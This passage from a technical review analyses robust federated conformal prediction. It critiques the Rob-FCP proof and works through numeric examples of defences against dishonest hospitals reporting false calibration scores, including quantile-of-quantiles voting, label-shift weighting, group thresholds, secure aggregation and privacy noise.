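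Replacing n_min with the honest clients' total sample size would not explain the plot either, because the penalty would still be about 0.8 for 20 clients with equal amounts of data and ten bins. At 95% confidence, the printed formula therefore cannot produce a tight interval when 40% of clients are malicious and all clients hold equal amounts of data. The plot may show a different expression or use a much lower confidence level, and checking the published code could show which.

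Rob-FCP's measured coverage is much better than any of these bounds. The experiments are evidence that the filter works against the attacks tested, but at those sample sizes the theorem gives almost no assurance about other attacks.

### Three gaps in the proof

The proof in Appendix C.1 has three problems besides the loose constants. They concern the distance the filter uses, the effect of discarding honest clients, and the claim that coverage approaches the target as data accumulate.

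The proof allows the filter to measure distance with any p-norm, such as the L1 distance (p = 1) or the Euclidean distance (p = 2). It bounds the error in the p-norm and then applies the same bound to the L1 distance. This step is valid only for p = 1, because the other p-norms can be smaller than the L1 distance, so a bound on them may not hold for it. The experiments used the Euclidean distance.

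The sampling penalty is still correct despite this problem. If every bin is accurate to within t, the Euclidean error is at most √H × t. Converting a Euclidean distance into an L1 distance multiplies it by at most another √H, which gives Ht, exactly r. The same fix works for every p, but not for the heterogeneity penalty, which needs an extra factor of √H for the Euclidean distance. With 100 bins, that factor makes the heterogeneity penalty ten times as large as the derivation implies.

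Equation 56 is missing a term for discarded honest clients. It states that each honest client's histogram lies within r of the average true histogram of all honest clients. But a client's histogram lies within r of its own true histogram, which can be up to σ away from that average, so the bound should be r + σ. The mistake is hard to see because the equation uses k both for the client in question and for the clients in the average.

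The missing σ matters when the filter discards a large honest client. Suppose nine honest hospitals hold a million scores each and a tenth honest hospital holds nine million. The server sorts scores into two bins. The nine smaller hospitals have 91% of their scores in the lower bin and the large one has 71%, so σ = 0.4. A single malicious hospital with 1,000 scores copies the smaller hospitals' histogram. Ten hospitals now have almost identical histograms, so the server discards the large one.

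At a 90% target, the threshold is the upper edge of the lower bin. Coverage is then 91% at the smaller hospitals and 71% at the large one, or 81% averaged over all the honest hospitals' patients. The published formula subtracts penalties of 0.003 for sampling, 0.0004 for heterogeneity and 0.01 for sketching, so it guarantees coverage of at least 88.6%. The theorem as printed is therefore false when sample sizes are very uneven.

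When all clients have the same number of scores, the theorem still holds despite the mistake, because its constants are loose. Each malicious client that is not removed then displaces exactly one honest client of the same size, and the missing term is at most 2sσ. The published formula overstates the malicious clients' share by at least a factor of h, which more than covers this term. For the Euclidean distance, the overstatement also covers the extra √H as long as h is at least √H + 2, for example with 12 honest clients and 100 bins. A tighter formula that uses the true share must include the missing term.

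Kang and colleagues write in their abstract that Rob-FCP's coverage is "asymptotically close to the desired coverage level", and they remark after the theorem that both bounds reach 1 − α when honest clients have enough data. This holds if honest clients' samples grow while malicious clients' samples stay the same size. If all samples grow together, N_mal/n_min stays constant and so does the heterogeneity penalty. For 60 honest and 40 malicious clients of equal size, the penalty is 120σ, so a σ of 0.01 makes the bound uninformative. The rounding error ε also vanishes only if the number of bins grows, and that number must grow more slowly than √n to keep r small.

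Part of this penalty reflects a real loss of coverage, which no proof could remove. Suppose 30 of the 60 honest hospitals treat one kind of patient and 30 treat another, and the 40 malicious hospitals copy the first group. With unlimited data, 70 hospitals have the same histogram and a suspicion score of 0, while the second group has higher suspicion scores. The server keeps 60 of those 70 and discards the whole second group. If the resulting threshold covers 90% of the first group's patients but 70% of the second's, honest patients get 80% coverage on average.

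If all honest hospitals have the same distribution, the theorem's qualitative claim still holds. In that case, for a fixed number of clients, the sampling penalty goes to zero as the sample sizes grow, and with increasingly fine bins the coverage approaches 1 − α whatever the malicious clients report.

### Why honest clients must be in the majority

The second step of the proof requires b < h. Its multiplier, (h − 1)/(h − b), increases as the number of malicious clients b approaches the number of honest clients h. With 100 clients, the multiplier is 1.7 for 30 malicious clients, 2.95 for 40 and 25 for 49, so the guarantee weakens well before half the clients are malicious. At b = h, a malicious client's neighbours may all be malicious, and the filter then puts no limit on what it can report.

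Suppose five of ten hospitals report the histogram (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and the other five report (0, 0, 0, 1). With h = 5, the server averages over four neighbours. Every hospital has four others with the same histogram, so all ten get a suspicion score of 0.

A better suspicion score would not help, because the server could receive the same ten histograms in two different cases. In the first, the first five hospitals are honest and the other five report false high scores to raise the threshold. In the second, the other five are honest but the model works badly for their patients, and the first five report false low scores. The server has to choose the same threshold in both cases. A threshold of 0.75 covers 95% of honest hospitals' patients in the first case and none in the second. A threshold of 1 covers everyone in both cases, but it puts every answer in the prediction set.

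Kang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can tolerate ⌈K/2⌉ or more malicious clients. This is right if "tolerate" means keeping both the coverage and the usefulness of the sets. Coverage alone is easier to protect. With a 90% target and half the scores false, it stays at about 80% or more even without a filter. A server that always chose the more cautious threshold could keep coverage higher, but its sets would be larger.

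## Thresholds that stay valid without identifying the dishonest clients

The server can also choose a threshold that stays valid whatever the malicious clients report, without using a filter. It must know an upper limit on the number of malicious clients or on the share of scores they hold. It can keep the pooled list and aim for higher coverage, or it can reduce each client's report to a single number and take one of the middle values.

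### A stricter target for the pooled method

If malicious clients hold a share m of the pooled scores, the server can run the pooled method with α(1 − m) in place of α. If those clients report the lowest possible scores, they multiply the miss rate by 1/(1 − m), which raises it to α. With m = 0.1 and a 90% target, the server aims for 91% coverage.

If two of the 20 hospitals are dishonest, each hospital reports 100 scores, and all of them treat the same kind of patient, the threshold is the pooled score with rank ⌈0.91 × 2,001⌉ = 1,821. The dishonest hospitals can supply at most 200 of the scores up to that rank, so at least 1,621 of them are honest, and coverage is at least 1,621/1,801, just over 90%.

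A proof in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* implies that this works for any sample size. If n_c of n calibration scores are clean, the miss rate at a tolerated rate α is at most α(n + 1)/(n_c + 1). The proof drops the contaminated scores and compares the new score only with the clean ones, which amounts to running the ordinary method on clean data at a slightly looser level. Replacing α with α(1 − m) makes the bound at most α, so the server needs no extra correction for a small sample. The proof assumes that the contaminated scores are independent of the clean ones, but counting ranks in the sorted list of scores gives the same lower bound on coverage without that assumption.

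If the honest hospitals have different patient populations, the server uses N + K instead of N + 1, which gives a rank of ⌈0.91 × 2,020⌉ = 1,839. At least 1,639 honest scores are then at or below the threshold, more than the 1,637 that the theorem of Lu and colleagues requires for 90% coverage averaged over the 18 honest hospitals.

If nobody lies, the stricter target makes the sets larger than necessary. A server that allows for a false share of 10% gets 91% coverage, and one that allows for 40% gets 94%. With normally distributed errors, intervals with 94% coverage are 14% wider than those with 90% coverage.

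The stricter target also makes the threshold easier to raise. Malicious clients can control it with a share α(1 − m) of the pool instead of α, so the server can protect itself against both kinds of false report only if m is below α/(1 + α), which is 9.1% at a 90% target. Near that limit the protection is weak. If false scores make up 5% of the pool and all lie at the top, the intervals are 21% wider than honest ones, compared with 18% at the ordinary target. At 9% they are about 100% wider, compared with 55%. Above 9.1%, malicious clients can make the intervals arbitrarily wide.

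### Corrections for known noise

Clarkson and colleagues adjust the rank in the opposite direction, because random label noise usually makes prediction sets too large. Their method, Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction (CRCP), assumes that the noise rate is known and that a wrong label depends only on the true label. Under those assumptions, a matrix of probabilities links the noisy scores to the clean ones, and inverting it gives an estimate of how many clean scores lie below any cutoff. CRCP then chooses the smallest rank i for which

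i/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α − ĝ + C.

Here ĝ is the estimated share of clean scores below the cutoff minus the share of noisy scores below it, and C is a margin for estimation error. With five classes, 10,000 calibration examples and 20% uniform noise, the formula for C gives 1.6 percentage points. This would explain why CRCP covered between 91.5% and 91.7% of the true labels in synthetic tests, against a target of 90%.

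A server can't safely use this correction against malicious clients, because they choose the distribution of the false scores. Suppose the server expects 20% of the scores to be noisy and mostly high, so it lowers the rank from the 90th percentile of the pool to the 85th. If that 20% is instead all at the bottom of the list, coverage falls to 1 − 0.15/0.8, or about 81%, compared with 87.5% without the correction.

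### One number per client

In FedCP-QQ, the quantile-of-quantiles method of Humbert and colleagues, each client sends only the ℓ-th smallest of its n scores, and the server sets the threshold to the r-th smallest of the K numbers it receives. (They write m for the number of clients and k for the server's rank.) An answer enters the prediction set if at least K − r + 1 of the clients' numbers are at or above its score. With 21 clients and r = 11, this is a majority vote, with 11 clients needed.

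A threshold's coverage is the share of new patients who score at or below it. If all scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the coverage of each calibration score, used as a threshold, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of the ℓ-th smallest of n scores therefore follows the distribution Beta(ℓ, n − ℓ + 1), whose mean is ℓ/(n + 1). If a hospital has 99 scores and sends the 92nd smallest, its threshold covers 92% of patients on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

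The server's threshold covers a share equal to the r-th smallest of K such draws, and the method's coverage is the expected value of that share. This coverage depends on K, n, ℓ and r but not on the data, so the server can compute it in advance and choose the pair (ℓ, r) with the lowest coverage that is still at least 1 − α.

At one extreme, each client has one score and the server ranks the K scores, as ordinary conformal prediction does. At the other, each client has unlimited data, so every client sends the true 90th percentile and the server can use any of the reports.

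An earlier federated method averaged the clients' quantiles, and one enormous report can shift an average arbitrarily far. (A trimmed mean, which drops the extreme reports first, would limit this.) Humbert and colleagues compared averaging with their own method on synthetic data with 50 clients of 20 scores each, where about 1% of the responses had very large errors. Their method gave almost the same interval as pooling all the scores, while averaging gave an interval so wide that its lower end did not fit in the figure. On each of five real regression datasets, averaging gave higher coverage and longer intervals than their method.

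### What b liars can do to the server's choice

Humbert and colleagues analyse only honest clients. We derived the bound below by combining their coverage formula with a count of places in the list, and it is not a published theorem.

Suppose b of the K numbers are false, and the threshold is the r-th smallest of all K. At least r numbers lie at or below the threshold, and at most b of these are false, so at least r − b are honest. The threshold is therefore no lower than the (r − b)-th smallest honest number. Fewer than r numbers lie strictly below the threshold, so fewer than r honest ones do, and the threshold is no higher than the r-th smallest honest number. The lower bound exists if r > b, and the upper bound exists if r ≤ K − b. Some r meets both conditions whenever a majority of clients are honest.

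Coverage for honest hospitals' patients is therefore between the expected values of the (r − b)-th and the r-th smallest of h draws from Beta(ℓ, n − ℓ + 1). These bounds hold for any false numbers, even if the dishonest hospitals coordinate and see every honest report.

A lemma in *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (2021) contains the same shift in ranks. If a share a of the machines is Byzantine, the lemma bounds how far the τ-quantile can move by the distance between the honest quantiles at levels (τ − a)/(1 − a) and τ/(1 − a). With τ = 11/21 and a = 5/21, these levels are 6/16 and 11/16, the same positions as in the count above. The lemma is about estimating statistical parameters and gives no coverage guarantee.

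Quantiles can also be estimated robustly in networks without a server. *Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations* (2025) has nodes exchange short messages and reduces finding any quantile to finding a median. That reduction requires the adversary's strength β to be at most ε^2.5/16, where ε is the permitted error. For ε = 0.05, β can be at most about 0.000035, so this result doesn't apply if a large minority of the nodes is malicious.

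### One score per client

With one score per client, the j-th smallest of h honest scores covers j/(h + 1) of patients on average. Suppose eight of 100 clients lie and the target is 90% coverage. If the server uses the r-th smallest reported score as its threshold, average coverage is at least (r − 8)/93, so r must be at least 92. It must also be at most 92, the number of honest scores, or the liars could push the threshold arbitrarily high. Setting r = 92 keeps average coverage between 84/93 and 92/93, or 90.3% and 98.9%.

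With nine liars, the floor is (r − 9)/92, which again requires r to be at least 92. But only 91 scores are now honest, so the liars could make the 92nd smallest number as large as they like. The method therefore works with at most eight liars. It is the same as pooling 100 scores, so it shares the pooled method's limit of roughly 9%.

### Ninety-nine scores per client

More scores per client raise the limit, because the numbers that honest clients report are then closer together. Suppose 21 hospitals have 99 scores each and five of the hospitals are dishonest. The server asks each hospital for its 92nd smallest score and uses the 11th smallest of the 21 reported numbers as the threshold. The threshold then falls between the 6th and the 11th smallest of the 16 honest numbers.

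The exact formula for the expected value is slow to compute in large federations, but the server can use bounds instead. Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction*, prove that the expected r-th smallest of K draws lies between the Beta distribution's quantiles at levels (r − ½)/(K + ½) and r/(K + ½). To allow for dishonest clients, the server replaces K by h, and for the floor it also replaces r by r − b.

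In the example, the floor is the 5.5/16.5 = 1/3 quantile of Beta(92, 8), which is 91.1%. The ceiling is the 11/16.5 = 2/3 quantile, which is 93.4%. A direct calculation gives about 91.2% for the floor and about 93.3% for the ceiling.

The undefended pooled method has worse lower and upper bounds on coverage. The five dishonest hospitals hold 23.8% of the scores, so they can either lower its coverage to 87% or make every prediction set include every possible answer. A stricter target would raise the minimum coverage to 90%, but the dishonest hospitals could still make every set include every answer.

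The 92nd score is slightly cautious, and the 91st also works. The table shows what the server gets with r = 11 for each choice, and what it would need if ten of the 21 hospitals could be dishonest.

| Liars allowed for | Score each client sends | Floor | If nobody lies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91st smallest of 99 | 90.1% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 92nd smallest of 99 | 91.2% | 92.3% | 93.3% |
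| 10 | 95th smallest of 99 | 91.1% | 95.3% | 97.8% |

No choice of r can tolerate more than ten dishonest clients among 21, and planning for ten makes the prediction sets larger even when every hospital is honest. With normally distributed errors, intervals with 95.3% coverage are about 21% wider than intervals with 90% coverage.

These percentages are averages over calibration runs, but the same reasoning gives the chance that a run's coverage falls below 90%. If each hospital sends its 92nd smallest score, an honest number falls below the true 90th percentile with probability 21.5%. The threshold falls below that percentile only if at least six of the 16 honest numbers do, which has probability 11%. If the hospitals send the 93rd smallest score instead, the two probabilities drop to 12.3% and 1%. The server could then promise at least 90% coverage in 99% of calibration runs, whatever the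 five dishonest hospitals send.

### How many liars each rule tolerates

The table below compares the two rules for 21 clients and a 90% coverage target. A rule tolerates b dishonest clients if coverage stays at or above 90% and the threshold never exceeds the highest number that an honest client reported (for the pooled method, the highest honest score).

| Scores per client | Pooled method, stricter target | Quantile-of-quantiles |
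|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 99 | 1 | 10 |

Larger samples don't reduce the dishonest clients' effect on the pooled method, because their share of the scores stays the same. In the quantile-of-quantiles method, b dishonest clients can still move the threshold by up to b places in the sorted list of client quantiles, but those quantiles are closer together when each client has more data. With 999 scores per hospital and five dishonest hospitals, the server can ask each hospital for its 904th smallest score and keep coverage between just over 90% and about 90.8%.

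The guarantee is also much stronger than the one for Rob-FCP's filter. For 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, with 1,000 scores each, the published penalty for Rob-FCP was about 150, and even a filter that compares cumulative shares had a penalty of 0.308. In the same setting, if each client sends its 910th smallest score and the server uses the 51st smallest of these as the threshold, coverage lies between 90.0% and 91.9%. Both calculations assume that the honest clients have identical score distributions.

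Every client sends one number and has one vote, so a dishonest client cannot take over the threshold by overstating its sample size, as it can when scores are pooled. But an attacker who can register as several hospitals gains several votes, so the server has to control who joins.

Zhang and colleagues mention EnCP, a related defence by Yang and colleagues outside the federated setting. It partitions the data and combines the parts by voting, which protects against a bounded number of poisoned training or calibration samples.

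### Hospitals of different sizes

The calculation above requires every client to have the same number of scores. If the numbers of scores differ, the honest clients' numbers no longer come from one Beta distribution, because a hospital with 1,000 scores estimates its 90th percentile more precisely than a clinic with 20. Humbert and colleagues extend both of their guarantees to unequal sizes. In their 2024 paper, client j, with n_j scores, sends its ⌈(1 − α)(n_j + 1)⌉-th smallest score, and the server chooses only its own rank.

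The server can adapt the high-confidence version to allow for dishonest clients. For each client, it computes the probability that an honest report would fall below the true 90th percentile. Because the server can't tell which clients are honest, it assumes that the h clients with the highest probabilities are, and calculates the chance that at least r − b of their reports fall below that percentile. This calculation uses the claimed sizes, so a false claim can distort the server's choice of r, but each client still has only one vote.

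Very small clients create another problem, because a client with fewer than nine scores has no finite threshold at a 90% target and so sends infinity. An honest clinic then has the same effect as a liar who raises the threshold. In the example with 21 hospitals and r = 11, five liars and six such clinics would together make the threshold infinite. Humbert and colleagues note that the guarantee allows other local ranks, so a small clinic could send its largest score instead if the server includes that choice in its calculation.

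Equal votes also waste data, because a hospital with 10,000 scores counts no more than one with 50, although the number it reports is far more reliable.

### Hospitals with different patients

The pooled method keeps its average coverage when honest clients differ, but the quantile-of-quantiles method can lose it. Suppose all 21 hospitals are honest and have 99 scores each, and every score at six of them is higher than every score at the other 15. If the server takes the 11th smallest of the hospitals' 92nd-smallest scores, the threshold comes from one of the 15 hospitals with low scores. It covers about 93.5% of patients at those 15 and none at the other six, so average coverage is 67%, compared with 90% for the pooled method.

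Humbert and colleagues bound this loss for honest clients. They fix the new patient's score and count how many clients report a number at or below it. If all clients have the same score distribution, this count is binomial, like the number of heads in tosses of identical coins. If the clients differ, the count is Poisson-binomial, as if each coin had its own probability of heads. Coverage falls by at most the average distance between these two distributions. The server can't compute that distance without knowing the clients' score distributions, and Humbert and colleagues leave open when it is small enough to ignore.

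A simpler bound also holds when some clients are malicious. Suppose that, for every cutoff, the share of patients scoring below it at each honest hospital is within κ of the share in the whole population that will use the prediction sets. The coverage of each honest hospital's number is then within κ of its Beta draw, so the lower bound on coverage falls by at most κ and the upper bound rises by at most κ. With κ = 0.01, the range of 91.2% to 93.3% in the example becomes 90.2% to 94.3%.

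If that population is the honest hospitals' patients and the histogram bins are fine enough, κ is at most half the heterogeneity σ. The published theorem for Rob-FCP has a heterogeneity penalty of 120σ for 60 honest and 40 malicious clients of equal size. The quantile-of-quantiles bound is therefore useful when honest hospitals differ slightly, but it gives no useful protection to a small group whose patients are very different.

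### The cost of sending only one number

When all clients are honest and have the same kind of patient, a single number from each client keeps coverage almost as close to the target as pooling all the scores. Humbert and colleagues calculated how far the best pair (ℓ, r) overshoots the target for many combinations of clients and sample sizes, and fitted a formula to the results. For 20 clients with 100 scores each, the formula gives an excess of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for pooled scores. Their faster method of choosing the pair overshoots more, but takes a few seconds even for a million clients with a million scores each, while the exact method can take hours.

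The server loses flexibility when each client sends a single number instead of a histogram. It has to choose ℓ before the clients report, and a number calculated for a 90% target can't be reused for a 95% target. With histograms, the server could compute thresholds for several targets and compare the clients' score distributions. The server also learns little from a single number about why a client differs from the rest, so it has no good way to tell a dishonest client from an honest hospital with difficult patients.

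## Honest clients with unusual data, and summaries the server cannot inspect

A hospital whose patients are hard to diagnose reports higher scores than the others, and so does a hospital that inflates its scores. A server that has only the histograms cannot tell the two apart.

### A hospital with harder patients

Suppose ten honest hospitals have equally many patients. At nine of them, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tenth treats more complicated cases, and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5. Pooling all ten gives a threshold of 0.931 for a 90% target. That threshold covers 93% of patients at the nine ordinary hospitals and 62% at the tenth, which averages to 90%.

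If the server runs Rob-FCP on the assumption that one client is reporting false scores, it discards the tenth hospital. With 1,000 scores per hospital and 15 bins, two ordinary hospitals' histograms are about 0.04 apart by chance, while the tenth hospital's is about 0.19 from each of theirs. Discarding it lowers the threshold to 0.9, which gives 90% coverage at the other nine hospitals, 60% at the tenth, and 87% over all ten. The median-based cutoff would also discard the tenth hospital, because its histogram is about six times as far from the median histogram as the others are.

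Coverage drops from 90% to 87% because the discarded hospital's patients still need prediction sets. The server meets its target across the nine hospitals it keeps, but the guarantee was meant for all ten. The same effect probably explains the lower coverage in Kang and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet test when the server overestimated how many clients were reporting false scores.

The filter caused very little of the low coverage at the tenth hospital. Coverage there was 62% before the removal and 60% after, so even a perfect filter would recover only two points. The tenth hospital's patients need a threshold of 1.35 for 90% coverage. If every hospital used that threshold, coverage at the other nine would be 100%, and a regression model's intervals would be 45% wider than with a threshold of 0.931.

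### Tests with uneven clients

Kang and colleagues tested Rob-FCP on data splits from very uneven (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1) to fairly even (0.9). In each test, 40% of the clients reported the lowest possible scores. Without a defence, coverage was between 78% and 85%. The table shows coverage with Rob-FCP for a 90% target.

| Dataset | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
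| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 91.3% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| PathMNIST | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% |

Coverage does not get worse as the split becomes more uneven. In another experiment, the sleep recordings were divided among clients by a patient attribute, such as the share of the night spent awake or in one of four sleep stages. Without a defence, coverage was between 83.5% and 84.1% for the five attributes. Rob-FCP restored it to 90.1% when the split was by time awake.

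These results show that the filter can find extreme liars among varied honest clients. A client that reports only the lowest score puts its whole histogram in one bin, at a distance of almost 1 from a typical honest histogram, while the tenth hospital in the example was only 0.19 away. Liars are harder to detect when they stay closer to the majority than an unusual honest client does. The noisy reports come nearer to this case, and Rob-FCP removed them less reliably.

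Kang and colleagues measured coverage on the pooled test data from all clients, so their figures cannot show whether one client's patients had much lower coverage than the rest.

### Copying an honest client

A malicious client can avoid standing out by copying an honest client's histogram. Copying works well as an attack on federated training, because clients' model updates differ a lot and a copied update gives one client's data too much influence. Kang and colleagues argue that copying does little harm in calibration, because a well-trained model's scores differ much less between clients than training updates do.

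In the Tiny-ImageNet test, where malicious clients copied a randomly chosen honest client, coverage stayed close to 90% even without a defence. Set sizes varied more. With uneven data, the undefended sets averaged between 37 and 48 labels, compared with 42 to 44 without malicious clients. But random copying is a mild attack, because the pool keeps roughly the same mixture of scores if each malicious client picks its own honest client to copy.

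An attacker could instead choose which client to copy. Suppose six of ten hospitals are honest and four are malicious, and each has many scores. Three of the honest hospitals have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other three have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.5. The table shows average coverage for the honest hospitals' patients.

| Reports from the four malicious hospitals | No filter | Rob-FCP |
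|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible scores | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Copy of a hospital with easier patients | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Copy of a hospital with harder patients | 92.9% | 95.0% |

Without a filter, copying an easier hospital does as much damage as reporting the lowest scores, because every copied score lies at or below the threshold of 1. Rob-FCP makes the result worse because the server discards all three hospitals with harder patients, just as it discarded one honest group in the earlier example when liars copied the other. The threshold drops to 0.9, and coverage at the discarded hospitals is 60%.

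Kang and colleagues are still correct that an imitator's effect is bounded, but the bound grows as honest clients' scores differ more, which is why their theorem includes the heterogeneity σ. Lari and colleagues point out that a poorly trained model makes honest clients' score distributions wider and less alike, so the bound is weaker for such a model.

### Correcting for a different mix of diagnoses

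One way to handle honest differences is to model their cause. Plassier, Makni and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift*, assume that clients differ only in how common each label is. A pneumonia case looks the same everywhere, but some hospitals see more pneumonia. This is called label shift. Their method, DP-FedCP, computes a threshold for one target client by giving each pooled score the weight

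share of its label at the target client / share of its label in the whole pool.

Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 calibration cases each. Tuberculosis makes up 10% of cases at nine hospitals and 50% at the tenth, or 14% of the pool. Tuberculosis scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all other scores between 0 and 0.5. Without weighting, the threshold for 90% coverage across the pool is 0.484, which covers only 73% of the tenth hospital's patients. Weighting tuberculosis scores by 0.5/0.14 = 3.57 and all other scores by 0.5/0.86 = 0.58, to match the tenth hospital's mix of cases, raises the threshold to 0.8 and coverage there to 90%.

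The correction fails if a hospital's patients are harder to diagnose for some other reason, such as an old scanner that blurs every image. The theoretical guarantee is also loose for an example of this size. Even if the server knew the true weights, the theorem would allow coverage to miss the target by about 12 percentage points. The bound on the additional error from estimating the weights exceeds 100%.

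The method did better in experiments than these bounds suggest. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Plassier and colleagues gave ten clients 3,950 calibration images each, 90% of them from the 500 classes with the lowest scores. An eleventh client had 500 images, 90% of them from the other classes. With a 90% coverage target, the weighted method gave the eleventh client valid coverage, while the unweighted methods did not.

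They did not test malicious clients, which could attack through the weights as well as the scores. The server estimates the weights from the number of training cases with each label, which the clients report themselves. In the tuberculosis example, suppose one of the nine ordinary hospitals leaves its scores unchanged but claims 9,100 tuberculosis cases instead of 100. Tuberculosis then seems to make up 55% of the pool, and its weight falls from 3.57 to 0.91. This cancels the whole correction, and coverage at the tenth hospital drops to 72%.

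The server can limit this damage by converting each client's counts to proportions and weighting each client by its verified size. Coverage at the tenth hospital would then be about 86% even if the lying client claimed that all its cases were tuberculosis.

### A separate threshold for each group

Wen and colleagues correct low coverage in particular groups by letting the threshold depend on the patient. Their method, GC-FCP, works as follows.

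1. The parties agree on groups based on the model's inputs, such as age bands or hospitals. A patient may belong to several groups.
2. Each client sorts its scores by the exact combination of groups a patient belongs to, and sends one T-Digest sketch for each combination.
3. The server merges the sketches and fits one number per group by quantile regression, a method that estimates a percentile instead of an average. A patient's threshold is the sum of the numbers for that patient's groups.

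GC-FCP guarantees each group coverage of at least 1 − α − sin(π/δ), where δ sets the size of the sketches. The sin(π/δ) term is 12.5 percentage points for δ = 25 and 1.3 points for δ = 250. In a test on CIFAR-10 with four overlapping groups, a single pooled threshold gave coverage between 85.6% and 93.6% across the groups, while GC-FCP with δ = 250 gave between 90.2% and 90.6%. For the group with the lowest coverage under the pooled threshold, GC-FCP increased the average prediction set size from 0.90 to 0.98 labels.

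In the example with ten honest hospitals, treating the tenth as its own group would give thresholds of 0.9 and 1.35, and coverage would be 90% at every hospital. But the tenth hospital's threshold would then depend only on its own scores, so if it lied, it could choose any value for its own patients.

Small groups are also vulnerable when many hospitals contribute to them. Suppose 20 hospitals hold 100 scores each, and 5% of every hospital's patients belong to a group that does not overlap with any other. The 19 honest hospitals supply 95 scores for this group. A malicious hospital could claim that all 100 of its patients belong to the group and so supply 51% of the group's scores, although it holds only 5% of all scores. It could then lower the group's coverage to about 80% or put every answer in the group's prediction sets. Verifying each hospital's total number of scores would not prevent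 this, because the malicious hospital reports its total correctly. Wen and colleagues leave adversarial clients to future work.

Groups could also make a filter fairer. If the server compared hospitals' histograms separately for each diagnosis, a hospital with many tuberculosis cases would no longer look unusual just because of its mix of patients. However, each histogram would then contain fewer scores. Histograms from two honest hospitals, with 50 scores each, differ by about 0.2 by chance, which is more than the difference between the tenth hospital and the others in the first example.

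### Summaries hidden from the server

Both corrections require clients to disclose more about their patients. Wen and colleagues warn that their sketches may reveal which groups a client's patients belong to, how many are in each, and roughly how their scores are distributed. They therefore assume a trustworthy server.

Secure aggregation removes the need to trust the server with individual reports, because it lets the server learn the sum of the clients' reports and nothing else about them. An appendix to *Armadillo* (2025) describes the usual technique. Pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers, and one client in each pair adds the number to its report while the other subtracts it. Suppose three hospitals have 40, 25 and 35 scores in a bin. The first and second share the secret 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 5. The hospitals send

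40 + 7 + 3 = 50, 25 − 7 + 5 = 23, and 35 − 3 − 5 = 27.

The secrets cancel in the sum, leaving the true total of 100. Real secrets are much larger, so a masked report reveals nothing about the true report. Each client also adds its own mask, which the protocol later removes from the total.

Secure aggregation protects honest clients' data, but it also hides the individual histograms that a filter relies on. An undefended server can use it because it needs only the total number of scores in each bin, whereas Rob-FCP has to compute the distance between every two clients' histograms. Lari and colleagues suggest computing the threshold from protected score summaries, but their filter still needs every client's histogram in readable form.

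### Checks on hidden reports

Cryptography can restore some of the server's control over reports it cannot inspect. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) extends secure aggregation with input validation, in which each client proves that its report obeys a stated rule without revealing the report. The rules limit the size of the report, for example its largest entry, the sum of its entries, or the number of nonzero entries.

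For a histogram, the server could require that no count is negative and that the counts add up to at most n_k, the client's verified number of scores. This would stop a hospital with 100 scores from submitting 10,000, but a false histogram with the right total would still pass. Suppose an honest hospital with 100 scores has the counts (50, 30, 15, 5) and a malicious one reports (5, 15, 30, 50). The two reports contain the same numbers in a different order, so no limit on their sum, largest entry or Euclidean length can reject the false report and accept the true one. If six hospitals send the first histogram and four send the second, only 77% of the pooled scores lie in the first three bins. At a 90% target, the threshold then rises to the top of the range and every answer enters the prediction sets.

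A stricter rule could limit the distance between a hidden histogram and a public reference histogram. The server could then filter reports it cannot inspect, but it would need a trustworthy reference, and the rule could again exclude honest hospitals with unusual data. In the first example, the limit would have to be at least 0.18 to admit the tenth hospital, so a malicious hospital could move 17% of its scores to the top bin and still pass. If such hospitals held 40% of the pool and ordinary hospitals held the rest, coverage for the ordinary hospitals' patients would rise from 90% to about 97%. The rule would still limit the damage, because without it the same hospitals could make the prediction sets useless.

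Input validation fits the quantile-of-quantiles method better, because each client has only one vote. Each client could send a list with a 1 in the bin that contains its local quantile and a 0 in every other bin, and prove that the list has this form. The server would add up the hidden lists, find the bin that contains the r-th vote, and use that bin's upper edge as the threshold. A malicious client could put its vote in any bin, but it could not vote twice. The counting argument for this method therefore still applies, and the highest possible threshold rises by at most one bin's width. In the earlier example with 21 hospitals, five of them dishonest, the server would keep average coverage above 91% without seeing which hospital reported which number.

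The protocol must also handle clients that fail the check. In the simpler version of Bell and colleagues' method, the server can detect cheating but may not obtain a result, so one malicious hospital could block calibration for everyone. With *Armadillo*, the server always obtains the sum of the valid reports.

### Noise added for privacy

Secure aggregation hides individual reports, but their total can still reveal something about the patients. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that including or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. Here ε is the privacy level, not the sketching error, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Lari and colleagues expect noise in the histogram counts to reduce robustness as well as accuracy.

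The noise has little effect on the threshold itself, because noise from different clients partly cancels in the total. With 100 clients, 1,000 scores each and 100 bins, Laplace noise shifts the threshold's place in the ranking by about 0.1 percentage points at ε = 1 and 1.3 points at ε = 0.1.

Privacy noise does not cancel when the server compares two clients. It raises the distance between two honest histograms from 0.04 to about 0.05 at ε = 1 and to 0.2 at ε = 0.1. The effect is greater for smaller clients, because the same noise is larger relative to their counts. If two honest clients have 100 scores each, the noise alone separates their histograms by 0.2 even at ε = 1.

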